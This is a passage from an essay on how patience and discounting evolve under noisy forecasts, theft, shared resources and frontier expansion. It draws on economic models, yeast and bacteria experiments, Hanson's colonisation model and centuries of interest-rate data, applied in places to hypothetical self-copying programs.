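A program may be certain that a reward will arrive but unsure what it will be worth. Gabaix and Laibson trace discounting in this case to noisy forecasts, as described earlier, and their formula has the same form as Sozou's.

If an agent simulates a future event and gets an estimate s, and similar events are worth μ on average, its best forecast is

μ + D(t)(s − μ), where D(t) = 1/(1 + αt) and α again measures the noise.

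Gabaix and Laibson illustrate this with a driver approaching a distant pothole. Hitting it would do 4 units of damage, and swerving around it would be as bad as 2 units of damage. Most potholes do about 1 unit of damage and are hard to judge from far away, so the driver's forecast averages only 1.3. The driver doesn't swerve, even though they care just as much about damage in a few seconds as about damage now.

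The same adjustment can make the future look better than it is. Suppose that projects earn one credit on average and α is 0.1. A project that will earn 3 credits in ten months looks, on average, as if it will earn 2, so the program undervalues it. But a project that will earn half a credit in ten months looks as if it will earn 0.75, and one that will lose a credit looks as if it will break even. If the loss is more than ten months away, the project looks profitable.

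Noisy forecasts also produce the changes of mind that Sozou's model doesn't. Suppose the program again chooses between 100 and 150 units, but the rewards are guaranteed and it has to estimate their values. Suppose also that such rewards are worth zero on average and that α is 0.1 a month. A year before the smaller reward is due, the program's estimates of the two average 45.5 and 53.6, so it will usually plan to wait for the larger. When the year is up, it can see exactly what the smaller reward is worth, but the larger is still six months away and its estimate averages 93.8, so the program will now usually take the 100. Gabaix and Laibson point out that such an agent wouldn't pay to bind itself in advance, because it expects to know more later. An agent that knew it had a problem with self-control might pay to do so.

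*Once Upon a Time Preference* reaches a related conclusion but starts from axioms of rational choice under risk. An agent that satisfies all of them has no pure time preference, but it still gives less weight to expected future utility if uncertainty increases over time.

### What better forecasts would change

The simplest way to improve a forecast is to run more simulations. Gabaix and Laibson note that averaging n simulations divides the variance of the error by n, which also divides α by n. The table shows the weight a program gives its own estimate, starting from an α of 0.1 a month.

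| Simulations | Event in 10 months | Event in 60 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 14% |
| 10 | 91% | 63% |
| 100 | 99% | 94% |

With 100 simulations, the program behaves almost as if it didn't discount, although its preferences haven't changed. This holds only if the simulations' errors are independent. If half of the variance comes from a flaw in the model that every simulation uses, α can't fall below 0.05, and the weight on an event 60 months away never exceeds 25%. A hundred identical copies that compare forecasts would face the same limit.

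Studies of people support the general prediction. Gabaix and Laibson cite evidence that people who score higher on intelligence tests have lower measured discount rates, and that people choose more patiently when they have an hour to think before dividing up a task. In another study, older workers who learned how much their pensions would grow if they retired later were four percentage points more likely to be working a year afterwards. Measured discount rates are also only weakly correlated across different kinds of decision, which makes sense if people forecast some things better than others. But each of these findings could have other causes. For example, intelligent people might be more patient for reasons unrelated to forecasting.

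A program could therefore gain some of the advantages of patience by learning to forecast, and one that completes longer tasks may have become better at forecasting without becoming more patient. But better forecasts don't always lead to more waiting. A program that expected to break even on a losing project would drop it once it could predict the loss. Its investments would then match their returns more closely, which would also help it in a market that rewards accurate beliefs.

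### A test for impatience

A researcher can test why a program favours the present by removing the risk and the forecast error and seeing whether its behaviour changes. Suppose the program takes 100 credits now instead of 150 in six months. The researcher could place the 150 credits with a trusted third party, guarantee that the program will still be running, and tell it exactly what the credits will buy. If it then waits, it was responding to risk or uncertainty. Removing them one at a time would show which mattered more.

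Cavatorta and Groom (2019) make the same distinction between doubt about whether a promised payment will arrive and pure time preference. The doubt adds to pure time preference, which would remain even if everyone agreed that the payment was guaranteed. An observer can also ask the program to estimate the probability of payment. *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* identifies two assumptions in Sozou's account: that the perceived chance of getting a reward falls hyperbolically with delay, and that people value the reward at its size multiplied by that chance. If the program's choices match the reward's size multiplied by its estimate, impatience is not needed to explain them.

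A program that still takes the 100 credits isn't necessarily impatient, because in a fast-growing line it may earn more by copying itself immediately than by waiting. The observer should repeat the offer with something the program values but can't reinvest, such as processor time reserved for a calculation it enjoys, and keep the program's other consumption equal at both dates.

The program must also believe the guarantee and be able to act on it. Collins notes that people often favour the present in experiments where payment is almost certain. He says this might be a habit from a more dangerous past, but warns that such explanations are easy to invent. Similarly, a program that follows a fixed rule suited to an unsafe server could keep taking the 100 credits on a safe one without being impatient by nature.

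## Checking whether rivals can take what is saved

A program can forecast perfectly and still lose its savings to a rival. Theft reduces its share of total savings more than an accidental loss of the same size, because the rival gains what the program loses. Thieves can also target the programs that have saved the most.

Suppose savings earn 5% per period and rivals capture 5% of the stock each period. A saver that consumes nothing multiplies its stock by 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975 per period, so the stock shrinks. After 100 periods, 1,000 units have become 779, and the rivals have collected about 4,650. Without them, the saver would have had about 131,500. If savings earn a return r and rivals capture a fraction q, the stock can grow only if

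(1 + r)(1 − q) > 1.

With a return of 5%, q must be below 4.76%, and lower still if the saver consumes anything.

Theft doesn't always help the impatient. If rivals take 5% of everyone's savings, a patient saver still gains on an impatient one as fast as it would without theft, even while both get poorer. Patience loses when thieves take a larger fraction from those who save more, or when resources have a safer use. For example, a line of agents that puts its income into copies that rivals can't seize will outgrow the patient saver, even if the number of copies grows by only 1% per period.

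### The farmer and the sheriff

Rivals can also take savings by threatening to do damage later. Levine, Modica and colleagues (2015) argue in *Evolution of Impatience* that such threats can favour impatience, because an agent that cares little about next year has little reason to fear being punished then.

Their game has two populations, farmers and sheriffs. Everyone starts a round with one bushel of wheat, and chance decides who meets whom. A farmer who meets no sheriff plants some of the wheat, eats the rest, and later eats the harvest. A sheriff who meets no farmer just eats the bushel. When a farmer and a sheriff meet, the round goes as follows:

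1. The sheriff sees how patient the farmer is, invests part of the bushel in the means of punishment, and demands a payment.
2. The farmer decides how much to plant and how much to pay.
3. In the next period, the farmer harvests the crop, receives an extra gain g from the meeting, and pays. The gain might represent protection or other services that a landlord provides.
4. In the period after that, the sheriff punishes a farmer who paid less than the demand.

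Planting k bushels produces Ak^α, and investing k bushels in punishment can destroy ABk^α, where A, B and α are constants. B is greater than one because destroying wealth is easier than producing it.

In present value, a farmer with discount factor δ loses δd by paying d bushels, since the payment is one period away, and δ²ABk^α by refusing, since the punishment is two periods away. The farmer therefore pays any demand up to δABk^α, and the sheriff demands exactly that much.

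The table works through an example with A = 1, α = 1/2, B = 1.2 and a perfectly patient sheriff.

| Bushels | Patient farmer (factor of 1) | Impatient farmer (factor of 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Planted | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Harvested | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Farmer's total without a sheriff | 1.25 | 1.19 |
| Sheriff's investment in punishment | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| Sheriff's demand | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| Farmer's total after paying, not counting g | 0.53 | 1.01 |

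The impatient farmer plants too little and loses about 0.06 bushels every round. But a sheriff demands only a quarter as much from that farmer. The farmer gives the punishment half the weight, which halves the demand. The sheriff also knows that threats work less well on this farmer and so invests less in punishment, which halves the demand again.

Levine and colleagues measure evolutionary success by total wheat, without discounting. By this measure, an impatient farmer gives up 0.0625 bushels in every round but avoids losing 0.54 bushels in each meeting with a sheriff. Impatient farmers therefore spread if the chance of meeting a sheriff is above 0.0625/0.54, or about 12%.

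As impatient farmers spread, sheriffs collect less and become rarer, which makes patience worthwhile again. If g is one bushel, the example settles with 88% of the population farming and about 15% of the farmers impatient. Levine and colleagues also allow every discount factor between zero and one, using an approximation that tracks the farmers' average. In the example, this average settles at about 0.88. More destructive punishment would lower it, and a larger gain from meetings would raise it.

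Sheriffs always evolve towards patience. Against a patient farmer, a patient sheriff gains 0.36 bushels after subtracting its investment in the means of punishment, while a sheriff with a factor of 0.5 invests less and gains only 0.27. This is the reverse of what would be best for the population as a whole, which would do best with patient farmers, who produce the most wheat, and completely impatient sheriffs, who would waste none of it on punishment.

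### What the result depends on

Impatience helps a farmer only if the sheriff can observe it. A perfectly patient farmer chooses whatever brings in the most wheat, so if sheriffs treated all farmers alike, no other farmer could do better. This is why a thief who takes the same fraction of every harvest gives impatient farmers no advantage.

The sheriff can judge a farmer's patience without seeing the farmer's preferences directly. An earlier version, *Evolving to the Impatience Trap* (Levine, Modica and colleagues, 2011), assumes that sheriffs learn how a farmer behaved only at the end of the farmer's life, and then infer how patient the offspring are. An impatient farmer loses wheat by planting too little, but sheriffs then demand less from the offspring. Rivals could similarly judge a program's patience from the records of its earlier copies.

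If sheriffs could observe farmers earlier, a patient farmer might pretend to be impatient. Levine and colleagues point out that only a patient farmer would bother, because building a reputation means giving something up now for a later benefit. Their 2011 model rules out this pretence because sheriffs observe behaviour too late for the farmer to profit from pretending.

The delay before the punishment also matters, because if the punishment came in the same period as the payment, the farmer would discount both equally, and impatience would not reduce how much the sheriff could demand. The rules also make punishment automatic. A sheriff who could decide afterwards might choose not to punish, and farmers who expected this would not pay.

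A patient farmer who could visibly commit to never paying would do even better than an impatient one. The sheriff would gain nothing by investing in punishment, and the farmer would keep the full 1.25 bushels. The advantage in this game therefore comes from being known to be immune to threats, and a farmer who gets that immunity through impatience loses the returns from long-term investment. People often find it hard to prove a commitment like this, but a program that can show a rival its code may be able to resist threats and still invest for the long term.

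Other kinds of conflict can favour either patient or impatient players. Levine and colleagues contrast their game with a standard model of bargaining, in which the patient player is stronger because it can wait for a better offer. They also cite a model of how members of the oil cartel OPEC divide their profits, in which impatient members need larger immediate payments to keep to the agreement.

### Waiting beside a faster user

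Savings can disappear without theft or threats if several agents draw on a resource that none of them owns. Suppose ten programs share a pool of credits, and each credit left in the pool becomes 1.2 credits next period. If all ten take equal shares, a program that leaves one credit can expect to get back only 0.12. Even a perfectly patient program that cares only about its own lineage should therefore take the credit now, although it should wait if it owned the credit.

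Microbes that feed on the same sugar face a similar problem. Yeast can ferment sugar quickly or respire it slowly. According to *Food environments select microorganisms based on selfish energetic behavior*, fermentation yields 2 units of the energy carrier ATP per unit of glucose, compared with 32 for respiration. *The tragedy of the commons in microbial populations* describes the resulting conflict, in which the population does best on average if every cell uses the sugar efficiently, but each cell reproduces fastest by consuming it as quickly as possible. A cell that uses sugar sparingly leaves more for later generations, much as a saver does, although it doesn't plan ahead. Whether its own descendants get that sugar depends on which other cells can reach it.

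MacLean and Gudelj (2006) tested this in *Resource competition and social conflict in experimental populations of yeast*, using two strains that had the same genetic background but processed glucose differently. The "cheater" used sugar quickly and wastefully, and the "cooperator" used it slowly and efficiently. *An evolutionary perspective on the Crabtree effect* explains that researchers can make a cooperator by disabling some of the proteins that carry sugar into the cell.

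MacLean and Gudelj grew the two strains in competition and modelled their biochemistry. Whether one strain eliminated the other or both survived depended on how the environment varied in space and time. In Innovations Report's *Survival of the selfless*, MacLean called it unexpected that a cooperative group could resist invasion by cheats. The researchers suggested that the ideal organism would switch between the two ways of using sugar as conditions changed.

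### The same bacteria in a flask and in droplets

In *Availability of public goods shapes the evolution of competing metabolic strategies*, Bachmann, Fischlechner and colleagues (2013) studied strains of *Lactococcus lactis*, a bacterium used in cheesemaking. When cells grow together in a liquid, the fast growers have the advantage. Bachmann and colleagues instead spread the cells among tiny water droplets in oil, so that the descendants of each founding cell had their own supply of sugar. Over many rounds of growth, they selected strains that produced more cell mass from the same amount of sugar. The mutations responsible changed how the cells took in glucose and broke it down.

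*Double emulsions as a high-throughput enrichment and isolation platform for slower-growing microbes* compares ordinary *L. lactis* with a mutant that has a lower maximum growth rate but uses glucose more efficiently. The ordinary strain gets 2 units of ATP from each unit of glucose when sugar is plentiful, while the mutant gets 3. When the two were grown in droplets, the mutant became more common from one transfer to the next.

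Suppose a fast strain doubles every hour and needs 3 units of sugar per new cell, while a slow strain doubles every hour and a half and needs 2. These growth rates are illustrative. An experimenter starts with 1,000 cells of each and 3 million units of sugar, and waits until the sugar is gone.

| Where they grow | Fast cells at the end | Slow cells at the end | Slow strain's share |
|---|---|---|---|
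| One shared flask | 938,000 | 96,000 | 9% |
| 2,000 droplets with one founder each | 501,000 | 751,000 | 60% |

In the flask, the fast strain eats most of the sugar before the slow one can use it. In the droplets, its speed doesn't help once its own sugar has run out. If the experimenter mixes the cells and puts them into new droplets each round, the slow strain makes up 88% of the population after five rounds.

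Private sugar doesn't protect the slow strain if the rounds are too short. The slow strain needs about 14 hours to use up its supply, while the fast strain needs only nine. If the experimenter mixed the droplets after ten hours, each slow founder would have about 100 descendants and each fast founder about 500, so selection would favour the fast strain even though no rival had taken the slow strain's sugar.

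Selection can therefore favor either of the two strains, depending on whether rivals can take what a strain gains by waiting. Programs that draw on a common pool of processors are like the cells in the flask, while programs with their own quotas, which they can save and rivals can't use, are more like the cells in the droplets.

The comparison needs a trade-off between speed and efficiency, which some organisms show only in certain conditions. *“Ant” and “Grasshopper” Life-History Strategies in Saccharomyces cerevisiae* reports that when glucose was limited, how fast yeast consumed it correlated negatively and strongly (−0.74) with how much growth it produced. The trade-off disappeared when the researchers included results from a glucose-rich medium. MacLean, Fuentes-Hernandez and colleagues (2010), in *A Mixture of “Cheats” and “Co-Operators” Can Enable Maximal Group Benefit*, found that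 a yeast population can do better when only some of its members use resources efficiently than when all of them do.

### Racing for unclaimed territory

Unclaimed territory is also a common resource, but agents have to reach it before they can use it. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models a wave of settlement spreading between the stars. "Seeds" land at "oases" such as stars, grow into colonies, and launch more seeds. Hanson assumes that nobody can enforce a claim to an empty oasis, so the first seed to land gets it. He also assumes that colonies have different values, or can develop them, and are free to act on them.

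After enough generations, the colonies at the front are those whose ancestors moved outwards at the highest average speed they could sustain. Each colony founds, on average,

G = R/(CA)

new colonies, where R is the resources that it has available for seeds when it launches them, C is the cost of a seed, and A is the number of seeds that it must launch for one to survive the journey. A lineage needs G to be at least one, or it dies out. At the front, G is exactly one. A lineage that founded more colonies than this could give up some of its growth to leave earlier or fly farther, and would pull ahead.

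Suppose each seed travels 10 light years at half the speed of light, which takes 20 years, and one in 1,000 survives. The table compares three launch dates for a colony whose resources double every ten years.

| Years before launch | Seeds launched | New colonies per colony | Average speed (as a fraction of light speed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 500 | 0.5 | 0.143 |
| 60 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.125 |
| 70 | 2,000 | 2 | 0.111 |

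The lineage that leaves after 50 years halves in number each generation and soon disappears. The one that waits 70 years multiplies, but after 10,000 years it is about 139 light years behind the front, and others have already taken many of the oases in the area it has reached. A colony that uses half its resources for its own enjoyment also needs 70 years to build 1,000 seeds, so its lineage falls behind too.

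Hanson finds that the colonists have "infinite patience" about investments whose returns keep up with the wave, although this looks like selection for impatience. In his model, the value of a new colony depends on its position relative to the front, whatever the date. Colonists would accept a return that arrives a thousand years later if it arrives correspondingly farther out, and they discount a return only if it leaves them farther behind. Under some further assumptions about how many seeds die on the way, Hanson also shows that colonists wait to launch until growth at home has begun to slow, because until then they gain more by building up resources.

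Their patience doesn't lead them to conserve what they find. Hanson compares the wave to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Collecting most of a star's light, for example, might take too long to give an acceptable return, so the colonists would leave most of it unused.

*Space races* questions how much selection such a wave would produce. Hanson's seeds make short journeys, so there are many generations in which faster lineages can displace slower ones. If colonists instead sent probes directly to distant destinations, there would be few generations, and the original colonists' preferences might last. Crossing 100,000 light years in steps of 10 takes 10,000 generations, compared with one for a single journey. Coordination could also weaken the selection. Hanson (2008) writes that the behaviour of our descendants on the frontier depends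 on how strongly they coordinate.

### The edge and the interior

Anders Sandberg replied to Hanson in the 1997 discussion of patient asexual minds, a year before Hanson's paper. He suggested that selection would differ between the edge of a settled region and its centre. Near the edge, ancestors who expanded quickly would leave descendants who did the same. In the centre, where settlers already controlled the matter, resources would be scarce and careful long-term planners would have the advantage. Sandberg expected these planners to build huge engineering projects to secure their future, and to keep improving their technology to stay ahead of the "smart barbarians" at the fringes.

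Hanson's model supports only part of this picture. In it, colonists who fall behind are assumed to keep the preferences of their ancestors at the front, so they hurry to catch up and leave few long-lasting settlements. Sandberg's planners would need to arise through a change in preferences or arrive later from elsewhere. Hanson accepts that slower waves could follow the first and use the resources it left. A second wave from the same origin, moving at 79% of the speed of the first, would have reached about half the volume.

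The planners would also need secure property. If newcomers could seize a project before it produced any benefit, the interior would have the same problem as the frontier. Hanson mostly sets this aside, because his model ignores differences in how hard oases are to defend. If defence is easy, slow projects can be worthwhile, and selection in the interior should favour those willing to wait for them.

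### Patient agents that spend early

An agent may put most of its resources into speed or weapons at the start and still be patient, because this spending can be an investment. Hanson's colonists spend heavily on seeds because arriving early secures territory for all later generations. The patient sheriff invests four times as much in punishment as a sheriff with a discount factor of 0.5 facing the same patient farmer.

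A patient agent can also benefit from investing in defence. Suppose the saver that loses 5% of its stock to theft each period can spend 20% of the stock once on protection that stops all theft. It starts out poorer than an otherwise identical saver without protection, but is ahead by the fifth period. After 100 periods, every 1,000 units it started with have become about 105,000, compared with 779 for the unprotected saver. An agent that planned to consume everything within four periods would have no reason to buy the protection.

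An observer who sees only a sudden fall in savings could mistake this purchase for impatience. As with other risks, removing the threat helps distinguish the two, because a patient agent can then stop buying weapons and return to ordinary investment. In the farming example, an impatient farmer plants only a quarter as much as a patient one even when there are no sheriffs left.

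## Checking the speed of selection against the human record

Selection for patience takes time, even where savings are secure. People have saved, lent and left property to their heirs for centuries, and enough records survive to check how quickly such selection could have worked.

### How long a takeover takes

Take a group's share of all wealth and divide it by everyone else's share. The result is 1/99 for a group with 1% of the wealth and one for a group with half. If the group's wealth grows faster than the rest by g per year, this ratio is multiplied by e^(gt) after t years. A group that starts with 1% therefore reaches half when

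t = ln(99)/g.

Since ln(99) is about 4.6, a group with a growth advantage of one percentage point a year takes about 460 years to go from a 1% share to half, and another 460 to go from half to 99%. For any other starting share s, ln((1 − s)/s) replaces ln(99) in calculating the time to reach half. The formula works for numbers of people as well as for wealth.

| Starting share | Advantage of 0.1 points a year | 1 point a year | 5 points a year |
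|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,200 years | 220 years | 44 years |
| 1% | 4,600 years | 460 years | 92 years |
| 0.1% | 6,900 years | 690 years | 138 years |
| One in a million | 13,800 years | 1,380 years | 276 years |

How long selection takes depends less on a trait's starting share than on the size of its advantage. Reducing the starting share from 1% to one in a million only triples the time, while making the advantage ten times smaller makes selection take ten times as long.

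Luck makes the result for a single family uncertain. If two families start equally rich and one's wealth grows one percentage point a year faster on average, that family has a 69% chance of being ahead after 25 years and an 84% chance after a century. This assumes that chance differences between their annual investment returns have a standard deviation of ten percentage points. A large group of patient families would gain more predictably if their luck was independent.

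### Mistaken investors disappear faster than impatient ones

Economists have mostly measured the speed of market selection for investors with wrong beliefs. Yan calibrated his model and found this selection excessively slow. Fedyk and Walden (2007), in *High-Speed Natural Selection in Financial Markets with Large State Spaces*, argue that having more assets can greatly speed up selection. In many cases the time needed is inversely proportional to the number of stocks, so an investor who would last 500 years in a market with one stock would last one year in a market with 500. When they calibrate the model to US stock data, the time needed is about 50 years. In a later calibration by Fedyk, Heyerdahl-Larsen and Walden (2013), in *Market Selection and Welfare in a Multi-asset Economy*, an investor who misjudges expected returns by 20% loses almost 95% of their wealth in about 25 years, equivalent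 to losing 11% a year.

These faster estimates don't apply to patience. Every extra stock gives a mistaken investor another bad bet, but an impatient investor overspends by the same amount however many stocks there are. With logarithmic utility, an investor whose discount rate is one percentage point higher than a rival's loses only 22% of their wealth relative to that rival over 25 years.

Even when individual losers disappear quickly, newcomers can replace them. *Learning fast or slow* uses complete data for the Taiwanese stock market and finds that day traders as a group lost money after fees in each of the 15 years studied. Many continued trading after long periods of losses, and new ones kept arriving.

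### What resets the process

The 460-year estimate assumes that nothing interrupts the patient group's gains. In practice, people start new businesses and make new fortunes, and there is no reason why the newly rich should be unusually patient. Suppose that patient people start with 1% of the wealth and gain one point a year, but that a fixed fraction e of all wealth passes to newcomers each year, and only 1% of the newcomers' wealth belongs to patient people. The patient group's share s stops rising when

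0.01 × s(1 − s) = e(s − 0.01).

| Wealth passing to newcomers each year | Share at which the patient group levels off |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 0.1% | 90% |
| 0.5% | 51% |
| 1% | 10% |
| 2% | 2% |

The patient group never takes over if this turnover is as large as its growth advantage, however long the contest lasts.

A wealth tax can have the same effect. If patient people are 1% of the population, and a government taxes all wealth at 1% a year and shares the proceeds equally, the patient group's share of wealth again levels off at 10%, provided nobody saves less because of the tax. Inheritance can also undo the gains. A one-point advantage multiplies relative wealth by 1.35 over a generation of 30 years, so the patient group's share falls if more than about 26% of its wealth goes to impatient heirs each generation and none flows back.

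Confiscation, like theft, sets back selection for patience only when it takes a larger share of wealth from the patient than from others. Losing nine tenths of its wealth would set back a group with a one-point advantage by 230 years.

### A model in which patient families grow

Stefanski and Trew (2023), in *Selection, Patience, and the Interest Rate*, apply selection to seven centuries of human history. They start from the observations that people differ in patience, children resemble their parents in it, and patient people have more children.

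In their basic model, households spend their wages and land rent on their own consumption, raising children and buying land to pass on. They care about their consumption, the size of their household and the future welfare of its members, which they discount by a factor β per 25-year generation. Children are partly a form of saving, so patient households have more of them, and the children inherit β exactly. In every generation, the size of one family line relative to another is multiplied by the ratio of their discount factors. Wealth followed the same rule in the earlier example of two savers, but here the rule also applies to the number of people.

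The average β therefore rises each generation by the variance of β divided by its mean. Selection is fast when people differ greatly in patience, and slows as the average rises unless the differences grow too.

Nobody measured patience in 1300, so Stefanski and Trew work backwards. They use experiments in Denmark and a worldwide survey to estimate how much people's discount factors vary today, choose the average to fit long-run returns on shares, and then ask what population 28 generations earlier would have produced this result. The correction can be enormous. If two lines have factors of 0.05 and 0.5 per generation, their relative size changes by a factor of 10²⁸ between 1300 and 2000, so modern data could contain no trace of a line that was once common. Stefanski and Trew therefore assume a mathematical shape for the distribution of β, which gives an average after t generations of

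0.573 × (4.1 + t)/(57.6 + t).

The interest rate roughly follows from this average, because in the basic model one unit invested returns about 1/β units a generation later.

| Year | Average factor per generation | Equivalent factor per year | Approximate interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1300 | 0.041 | 0.880 | 13.7% |
| 1650 | 0.145 | 0.926 | 8.0% |
| 2000 | 0.215 | 0.940 | 6.3% |

In the full basic model, the interest rate falls by nine points. To see how much of this comes from selection, Stefanski and Trew run the same model with a single level of patience. In that version, slowing economic growth lowers the rate by less than two points. They attribute the rest of the fall to selection.

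They also build two more realistic versions. One lets people accumulate capital and matches the historical growth of population and income. Without selection, interest rates would have risen by more than two percentage points in this version, since people who expect to be richer are less willing to save. The other also has parents save more as lives lengthen, which roughly cancels the effect of growth. The table compares the fall in interest rates due to selection in each version with the observed fall, in percentage points.

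| Measure | Observed | Basic model | With growth | With growth and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate in 1325 minus rate in 2000 | 6.8 | 6.6 | 7.7 | 6.7 |
| Fall along the average trend | 10.9 | 6.4 | 7.3 | 6.5 |
| Highest rate minus lowest rate | 13.7 | 7.5 | 9.2 | 7.4 |

Selection accounts for all of the fall when measured between the first and last dates, but for about three fifths to two thirds of it when measured along the trend. In the published version, Stefanski and Trew (2024) describe selection alone as the key to the decline, a stronger claim than the second and third rows support.

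The model matches some evidence it was not built to fit. The version with growth matches both the level and the rise of the British investment rate until about 1800. In the basic model, a plague that kills 30% of every family line plausibly lowers the interest rate by nearly 1.5 points, because land becomes plentiful relative to people. The plague doesn't change the relative sizes of the lines, since all lose the same fraction.

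### Weak points in the model

The model's starting population is deduced, so it isn't evidence that people were impatient in 1300. The deduction also assumes that modern differences in measured patience are real differences in preferences. If half of the measured variance came from errors or people's circumstances, selection today would be half as fast as the model implies.

The model also requires large differences in family size. With its calibrated values, a line whose β was one standard deviation above average multiplied about 1.47 times as much per generation as the average line in 1300, and 1.14 times as much in 2000. In the German survey data that Stefanski and Trew analyse, people who describe themselves as patient do have more children, after allowing for age, income and other characteristics. But that is not enough to support the model's speed of selection, which depends on how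 many more children they have.

Exact inheritance is another strong assumption. Stefanski and Trew test random errors that make children slightly more or less patient than their parents, and find that these speed selection up, because the more patient children start family lines that keep growing. They acknowledge that children might instead tend to be closer to the average than their parents, but think this tendency would have to be very strong to cancel the effect. Marriage alone could halve the speed of selection. This would happen if people chose partners without regard to patience and each couple behaved like the average of its two members, because the variance in patience would then be half as large among couples as among individuals.

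The model explains changes in the interest rate better than the rate's level. The approximation gives about 6% for the year 2000, compared with 2–3% in the global data. Part of the gap arises because the model is meant to estimate the return on shares, while the data are rates on government debt.

### Seven centuries of interest rates

*Long-Run Trends in Long-Maturity Real Rates 1311-2022* (Rogoff, Rossi and Schmelzing, 2022) examines long-term loans that lenders made voluntarily to governments. It finds that interest rates, adjusted for expected inflation, fell by about 1.7 percentage points per century. Departures from this trend typically halved within one to three years. The researchers found few lasting breaks, mainly around the Black Death and a wave of government defaults in 1557.

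Causes that began in the last few decades can't easily explain such a long decline. Population and output growth don't explain it either, because for most of the period they rose while interest rates fell, and in standard models faster growth raises rates. A slow increase in patience would fit better.

The timing fits selection less well. In the approximation above, selection lowers the interest rate by 5.6 points between 1300 and 1650 but by only 1.7 points in the next 350 years, or about half a point per century. If the true trend is a straight line, as Rogoff and colleagues conclude, something else must explain most of the later fall. The last 150 years of data can't settle the question, since the long-run trend would lower the rate by only about 2.5 points over that period and, according to NBER's *The Real Interest Rate Decline in Long Historical Perspective*, the pattern doesn't appear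 in those data alone.

Safer lending could produce the same decline without any change in patience. A medieval lender who charged a king 12% and had an 8% chance each year of losing everything could expect to earn about 3%. With no risk of default, the lender could charge 3% and expect to earn about the same. Rogoff and colleagues list falling default risk among the possible causes, along with bonds becoming easier to sell and people's time preference changing as they grew wealthier.

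Stefanski and Trew cite figures from the economic historian Gregory Clark that show the return on English land falling from around 10% in the thirteenth century to 1–2% today. This return doesn't depend on a borrower repaying a loan, so default by rulers is unlikely to explain the whole decline. However, medieval landowners could lose their property to a rival or the crown, and a buyer who feared this would have paid less for the land and earned a higher return while keeping it.

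### Who had the children

Clark attributes falling interest rates to economically successful people having more surviving children. He and Gillian Hamilton tested this in 2006 using English wills from 1585 to 1638, which usually named nearly all of a man's surviving children and recorded what he left them. The richest men left about twice as many children as the poorest. A rich man's children couldn't all inherit his position, so many moved down the social scale, and Clark argues that they took their parents' habits with them.

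If patience itself caused a gap that large, selection could easily have made it common. A trait that doubled the number of surviving children would spread from 1% of the population to half in fewer than seven generations. If it raised the number by 10%, this would take 48 generations, or about 1,400 years. The wills show how many children rich men had, but they don't measure patience, and a man could be rich because of an inheritance, a good trade or luck. Poor men were also less likely to make wills, although the records do include labourers with few possessions.

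Stefanski and Trew's model roughly reproduces the relationship in the wills for bequests of up to five times the median. Selection for patience could therefore have produced Clark's pattern, but so could selection for any other inherited trait that made people rich, or the effect of food and housing on children's survival.

The economists Oded Galor and Ömer Özak looked for selection across places instead of over time. In *The Agricultural Origins of Time Preference* (2016), they argue that patience was a greater advantage where planting brought a higher return, since farmers who gave up food now to plant for later could feed more children. They compare regions by how many calories local crops could yield and how long the crops took to grow, and find more long-term orientation today where the potential return was higher. To separate the effect of crops from other features of a region, they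 use the new crops exchanged between the Americas and the rest of the world after Columbus's voyages. They also study the children of immigrants, who live under the same institutions as their neighbours but whose ancestors farmed elsewhere.

The new crops make it less likely that patient people simply settled on better land. The evidence from immigrants suggests that families pass something on, but that could be a custom parents teach. Galor and Özak attribute the effect to a combination of selection, adaptation and learning. Their comparison can therefore support the idea that farming had a lasting influence on patience, but it doesn't show that patient farmers had more descendants.

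The evidence on wealth is more direct and comes from living people. In *Time Discounting and Wealth Inequality* (2020), Thomas Epper, Ernst Fehr and colleagues offered about 3,600 middle-aged Danes real choices between earlier and later payments and linked those choices to official wealth records. More patient participants consistently ranked higher in the wealth distribution, and much of the association remained after the researchers controlled for income, education, parents' wealth and difficulty borrowing.

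Selection through wealth needs this to start, but the evidence covers only part of one lifetime. We can't tell from a higher rank how much faster patient people's wealth grows, or whether their heirs keep it. Savings can also make it easier to choose the later payment. The statistical controls reduce this reverse-causation problem but can't remove it completely.

### Selection or learning

Average patience can rise because patient people have more children or because individuals become more patient. In a hypothetical population, half the people are patient. The patient people have 2.2 surviving children each, the others have 2.0, and every child takes after its parents. In the next generation, 52.4% will be patient. If a survey then finds that 60% are patient, selection explains only 2.4 of the 10 extra percentage points. The rest must come from schooling, upbringing, safer property or some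 other influence on individuals.

Doing this calculation for a real population requires data on how patient parents are, how many children they have and how patient those children are as adults. Some of this data exists. Stefanski and Trew cite studies of Danish and Bangladeshi families in which children resemble their parents in patience, and others from Bangladesh and India in which patient people have more children. All of this evidence is modern, but most of the selection in the model happened before 1650.

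Selection works equally well whether children inherit patience genetically or copy it from their parents, and Stefanski and Trew leave the mechanism open. Teaching is a rival explanation only when it makes children different from their parents. Economists have described how parents might deliberately make their children more patient when the family's prospects make patience worthwhile. This could change a society within two or three generations, much faster than selection would with modest differences in family size.

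Wealth could also cause patience, for instance if richer people spend more effort imagining their future. Stefanski and Trew reply that interest rates fell for centuries before incomes began to rise quickly. They also reject longer lives as the main cause, since life expectancy hardly changed before the nineteenth century. The timing rules out some causes of the early decline in interest rates, but not safer property or a gradual spread of saving habits between unrelated families.

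### Hanson's puzzle about long-lived institutions

Selection for patience through families is uncertain, but institutions might be a better place to look for it. A church, university or foundation can outlive its founders and reinvest for centuries. Hanson asks in Overcoming Bias' *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe* why none has become dominant by saving, given that financial returns have long been well above growth rates.

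An institution that owned one millionth of the world's wealth, earned 5% a year and spent nothing would own half of all wealth after about 690 years if total wealth grew at 3% a year. An institution founded in the fourteenth century could have done this by now. However, if it spent or lost 2% of its wealth each year, its share would not grow.

The returns in the example may be too high for a cautious investor. *Statistical analysis and stochastic interest rate modelling for valuing the future* (2019) finds that real interest rates were negative about a quarter of the time. They averaged below zero across all the countries surveyed and only 2.8% among the stable ones, slightly less than the growth rate assumed here. To earn 5%, the institution would have had to hold riskier investments through every war and default. This weakens the puzzle but doesn't remove it, because an institution could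 spread its wealth over many countries and kinds of property.

The first of Hanson's three explanations is that genes still set the discount rate. Parents share half their genes with a child, which in Rogers's theory gives a return of roughly 2% a year. Hanson thinks this is not a bad approximation to actual returns. If human preferences also govern institutions, the long lives of institutions make no difference to the rate.

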